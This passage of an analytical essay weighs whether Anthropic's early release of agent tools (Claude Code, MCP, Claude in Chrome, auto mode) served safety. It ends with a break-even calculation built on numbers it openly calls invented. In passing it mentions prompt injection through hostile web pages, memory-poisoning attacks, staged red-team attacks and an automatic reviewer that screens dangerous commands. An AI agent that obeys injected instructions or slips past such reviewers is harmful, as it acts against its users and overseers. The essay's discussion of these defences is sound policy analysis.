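4. Rivals copy those defaults, and would not soon have reached them alone.
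5. The harm this prevents is greater than the harm from agents spreading sooner.

### Were agents coming anyway?

Rivals were already offering coding agents, which mostly supports Anthropic's case for building its own. The case for creating a common protocol is less clear, because no large rival had published one.

Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, makes the general case in a July 2025 80,000 Hours interview, *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*. He expects that if everyone who shares his worries about AI stayed away from AI companies, progress would slow only slightly, because the remaining companies would take the investment and much of the talent. He also thinks many of those involved don't believe in the risks and some may not care about them, so he rejects the common description of AI as a race that every company would like to leave if the others did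 too. He has a large financial stake in the answer because his wife is Anthropic's president and one of its co-founders.

The objection to the argument that agents will be built anyway is that it leaves out timing. If agents arrive six months later, everyone has six more months to prepare. Every company can also make the same argument by pointing to the others. If four companies each speed up by a month or two because they expect the others to, the combined effect could be larger than any of them would admit.

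In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, from early 2025, Amodei said the company had delayed its first version of Claude by about six months because it was unsure how safe the model was and whether it wanted to start a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT and the race started anyway. Amodei thinks the delay had real commercial consequences. This is only one case, but it supports Karnofsky's view that a company waiting alone may slow only itself.

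But if rivals were about to build capable agents, they would soon have faced user fatigue and prompt injection too, and would have had their own reasons to build safeguards. The more certain it is that agents were coming, the less harm Anthropic did by releasing early, and the less its example was needed.

### Do early builders set the defaults?

MCP is the best evidence that competitors adopt what a safety-focused developer builds. Microsoft, OpenAI and Google adopted Anthropic's format within months. But they mainly adopted a way to exchange messages, and each company still decides when its own application asks for approval. Anthropic's framework mentions a choice between granting access once and granting it permanently, but Anthropic added that choice in its own products, and a rival that supports MCP has to build it separately.

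Anthropic also reviews servers before listing them in its directory, and it advised NIST that people should first try servers from outside the directory in a sandbox. In December 2025 Anthropic had just over 75 connectors in the directory and counted more than 10,000 active public servers, so it had reviewed less than 1% of the total. Those 75 probably get far more use than most of the others, but because the protocol is open, anyone can publish a server without Anthropic's review.

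An early builder's omission can also become a default, as happened with login. On launch day, Willison (2024) noted that the first specification already described connections to outside servers over the web, so the designers expected remote servers before they had a standard way to control access to them. The maintainers later added a login standard, but it is still optional.

This history fits poorly with the idea of designing security in once. A letter Anthropic sent to NIST a month before publishing that idea is closer to what happened. The letter says that incentives in the field reward companies for shipping fast and connecting broadly, and that people learn safe habits mostly from experience rather than from a design made in advance, just as they learned not to put credit card numbers in emails.

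Defenders can reply that the lack of authorisation did limited damage, because most early servers were local and OpenAI announced its support on 26 March 2025, the same day as the version that added authorisation. A shared protocol also let the maintainers fix the problem in one place. This is a good argument for a common protocol, but it doesn't depend on Anthropic writing it, and Microsoft contributed to the login rules.

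### Were Anthropic's choices safer?

OpenAI's early design for Codex was arguably safer than Claude Code's original default in one respect, because its sandbox limits the damage even when nobody is paying attention. Claude Code's default looks strict, and Anthropic's framework presents its approval prompts as a way to keep people in control, but users tired of them.

Anthropic was more careful with Claude in Chrome, an agent that works in a web browser. Web pages can contain hostile instructions, so the company first gave the agent to about a thousand experienced subscribers. It used what it learned from them to build safeguards, then opened the agent to all paying users.

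Matuschak objects that the 2023 statement does not discuss incentives. Anthropic's founders, investors and employees all stand to gain if it moves faster, and he thinks a claim that they will resist that incentive needs a long justification. Anthropic has since argued that the market broadly rewards security, because large companies and regulated industries won't trust agents with sensitive work without guarantees. If so, commercial pressure is less worrying, but a safety-focused builder is also less necessary, because OpenAI and Microsoft sell to the same customers and have the same incentive to make their agents secure.

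Critics sometimes say Amodei thinks only he can build AI safely and so wants to control the industry. Fortune (2025) reports that he called this an "outrageous lie" and links the accusation to Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia. The norm-setting argument needs only a weaker claim, that Anthropic is safer than whichever company would otherwise have been early. That company would most likely have been OpenAI, which had also given safety as a reason for releasing ChatGPT plugins gradually, so the difference in safety may be small.

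### Did rivals copy the safeguards?

Amodei's best example of Anthropic's influence is its responsible scaling policy, which requires stricter safeguards as a model becomes more dangerous. Anthropic published it first, and he told the Council on Foreign Relations that the other companies followed within a few months. He added that Anthropic sometimes follows the other companies.

The order of events doesn't show that one company caused the others to act. AI companies face many of the same governments, customers and critics, and several could have been drafting similar policies at once. The evidence of influence is somewhat stronger for interpretability, because Amodei describes how it worked, through job candidates and reputation, but his account comes from the company that claims the credit.

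Rivals clearly copied MCP and Agent Skills, both of which help agents do more. The evidence that they copied Anthropic's safeguards is weaker, since OpenAI had a sandbox before Anthropic did and was probably already working on its automatic reviewer when Anthropic released auto mode.

Karnofsky thinks a safety-focused company can spread its methods if it keeps the "safety tax" low, meaning the money or performance a company gives up for safety. Auto mode fits this well because it blocks dangerous commands and also interrupts programmers less. But rivals already want to build safeguards that improve their products, and they have little reason to copy ones with a high safety tax. Anthropic's example matters most for safeguards between these extremes, where the tax is low enough for competitors to accept but they would otherwise have overlooked the safeguard or put it off.

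Regulation could spread the expensive safeguards. Karnofsky hopes that a frontier company can try out policies that governments later make compulsory, and he doubts that AI risk can become really low without government rules. For agents, however, Anthropic has asked NIST to concentrate on measurement and information sharing and to avoid detailed technical requirements, arguing that designs are changing too fast for such rules. That may be right, but it means Anthropic is not trying to make its own safeguards mandatory.

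### Did use produce knowledge that others could apply?

Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that nobody truly knows what a model can do until a million people are using it. Arithmetic supports him. If an agent makes a serious mistake once in 100,000 sessions, a thousand testers running 20 sessions each would have about a one-in-five chance of seeing it. A million users running sessions at the same rate would see it about 200 times.

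Anthropic's data from real use also showed that people handle permission prompts less carefully and interrupt the agent more as they gain experience. The company told NIST that a reasonable theory would predict the opposite. Safeguards designed from that theory would have been based on a wrong picture of how experienced users behave.

Anthropic says it can follow a Claude Code session from start to finish but cannot reliably connect the separate requests that come from other companies' agents. It therefore needed its own product to study whole sessions. This is a better reason to build a harness than detecting criminals, which doesn't depend on Claude Code.

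Much of its other safety knowledge did not depend on a wide release. Anthropic hired the testers for its test of dangerous commands, for example. It also told NIST that the attacks it was tracking, such as planting false information in an agent's memory, came from its own research and staged attacks, not from incidents it had observed. Staged attacks by Apollo Research also improved auto mode. Anthropic reports that, on a set of attacks it never saw, the improved version caught about half of those it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. The Chrome agent shows that a company can learn from real use with a thousand users.

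Cases where another company used what Anthropic learned are harder to find. Anthropic published its findings and its sandbox code, so others could have used them, but in April 2026 it still said it hoped sharing such evidence would become common. OpenAI reported similar bad habits that month, but it had found them among its own staff.

Anthropic has also argued from its data that governments should not require people to approve every action an agent takes, because this slows work without necessarily making it safer. The results on tired users support that conclusion. But a company selling long-running agents would prefer it anyway, so the case for it should rest on the experiments and not on Anthropic's recommendation.

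### Could the argument justify any release?

Critics can say that every outcome seems to support the argument. If agents turn out to be harmless, releasing them did no damage, and if they are dangerous, it was important to find out early. If rivals copy a safeguard, the developer's example worked, and if rivals build the safeguard first, the race to the top is going well. Any company with a safety team could give the same reasons for a release.

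The safety argument for building agent infrastructure supports the same actions a company would take for profit. Dubach's *Two Anthropics* describes the reasoning that a safety-focused lab has to compete at the frontier, because otherwise labs that care less about safety will set it. Success there attracts researchers and gives the lab credibility with governments. It also brings in billions of dollars, so the lab's releases are weak evidence of its motive.

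Some critics think the policy has already shifted. On the Effective Altruism Forum, *What could be more topical on the EAF* alleges that Anthropic's leaders gave early investors and staff the impression that it would release only "second-best" models. It then released models that it described as advancing the frontier, without clearly acknowledging a change. The critic concludes that employees should think of Anthropic as an ordinary AI company in a race. What the leaders told people is disputed, and giving a private impression is different from publishing a promise. But if the commitment was real and Anthropic dropped it when it became hard to keep, people have less reason to trust its judgement about agents.

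The best-supported reply is that Anthropic has sometimes chosen the slower option. It delayed the first Claude, limited the Chrome agent and is limiting the hardware standard now. Caution and profit conflicted in these cases, at least in the short run, so they are better evidence about the company than releases that served both. Anthropic could answer the objection more fully by stating in advance what would make it hold an agent back. For instance, it could promise not to remove limits on an agent until its reviewer catches a fixed share of planted dangerous commands. A scaling policy already sets such conditions for models' most dangerous abilities.

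Defenders can also point to what Anthropic would have lost by staying out. It would have seen individual requests to Claude but not whole sessions, and would have had no widely used harness for testing a reviewer. It would also have had less to offer NIST, and no protocol to bring to the Agentic AI Foundation. These advantages could matter more as agents become more powerful. For now they mostly benefit Anthropic, and they make the public safer only if Anthropic uses them well or other companies learn from them.

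### A break-even sum

Building early is worth it if:

chance that rivals adopt a safer practice because of it × harm avoided if they do > months of acceleration × added harm per month

Nobody has measured most of these quantities, so the numbers here are invented. One unit of harm could be a serious accident, such as an agent deleting a company's customer records.

| Input | Invented value |
|---|---|
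| Chance that rivals adopt a safer practice because of the early release | 25% |
| Harm avoided if they do | 40 units |
| Months by which the release speeds up agents | 2 |
| Added harm per month | 5 units |

The expected gain is 25% of 40, or 10 units. The loss is 2 × 5, also 10, so the release just breaks even. Doubling either the 25% or the 40 changes the ratio of gain to loss as much as halving either the 2 or the 5. Knowing where the 40 units come from helps show which input decides the result.

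A safer practice prevents some share of the monthly harm, and it makes a difference only until rivals would have adopted something as good on their own. Suppose it prevents 40% of the 5 units a month, and rivals would have needed another 20 months. Then it avoids 5 × 40% × 20 = 40 units. The monthly harm now appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels out, which leaves a simpler test:

chance of copying × share of harm prevented × months rivals would otherwise have needed > months of acceleration

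With the invented numbers, the left side is 25% × 40% × 20, or 2 months. Other values give very different limits:

| Invented case | Chance of copying | Share of harm prevented | Months rivals would have needed | Acceleration that cancels the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 25% | 40% | 20 | 2 months |
| Weak safeguard | 25% | 10% | 20 | About 2 weeks |
| Rivals nearly finished | 25% | 40% | 1 | About 3 days |
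| Rivals nearly finished, and certain to copy | 100% | 40% | 1 | About 12 days |
| Rivals far behind, and likely to copy | 50% | 40% | 36 | About 7 months |

The result depends on how long rivals would have taken. Neither the chance that others copy the safeguard nor the share of harm it prevents can exceed 100%, so the acceleration a release can justify is at most the time by which it brings the safeguard forward. If rivals were a month away, even a perfect safeguard that everyone copied would justify only one month of acceleration.

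This is a problem for Claude Code, because Anthropic's example probably brought Codex's safeguards forward by very little. The release passes the test only if it also sped up agents by very little. That is possible, since the earlier estimate of the speedup ranges from zero to three months.

The case for MCP may be stronger, because without it companies might have kept using incompatible connectors, each with its own security flaws, for years. But MCP probably sped up chat products' use of outside services by more, perhaps three to nine months. If the speedup was six months and rivals had a 50% chance of copying a safeguard that prevents 40% of the harm, they would have to have been 30 months behind for the safeguard to offset the speedup.

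The simpler test assumes that agents do the same amount of harm every month, which defenders have good reason to reject. Suppose the harm is 5 units a month for the first 15 of the 20 months and 50 units a month for the last five, as agents become more powerful. At the starting chance and share, the expected gain rises from 10 units to 32.5. If the release brought forward only the early, weaker agents, the added harm is still 10 units and the release is clearly worth it. If wider use also helped companies build the powerful agents two months sooner, the added harm is 2 × 50 = 100 units. The result then depends on how much wide use helps companies build stronger models, and the evidence on that is thin.

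A more pessimistic view of AI weakens the case for Anthropic building agent infrastructure. In 2023 Anthropic wrote that it should act as though making advanced AI safe might be close to impossible, until it had enough evidence otherwise. If it is close to impossible, today's safeguards would prevent only a small share of the eventual harm, and each month of delay would be more valuable.

The calculation also leaves out the benefits of agents. If agents arrive earlier, they fix software sooner and let more people do work that used to require a programmer. Someone who expects these benefits to outweigh the harm would count the months of acceleration as a gain, and could support both releases even if no rival copied a safeguard.
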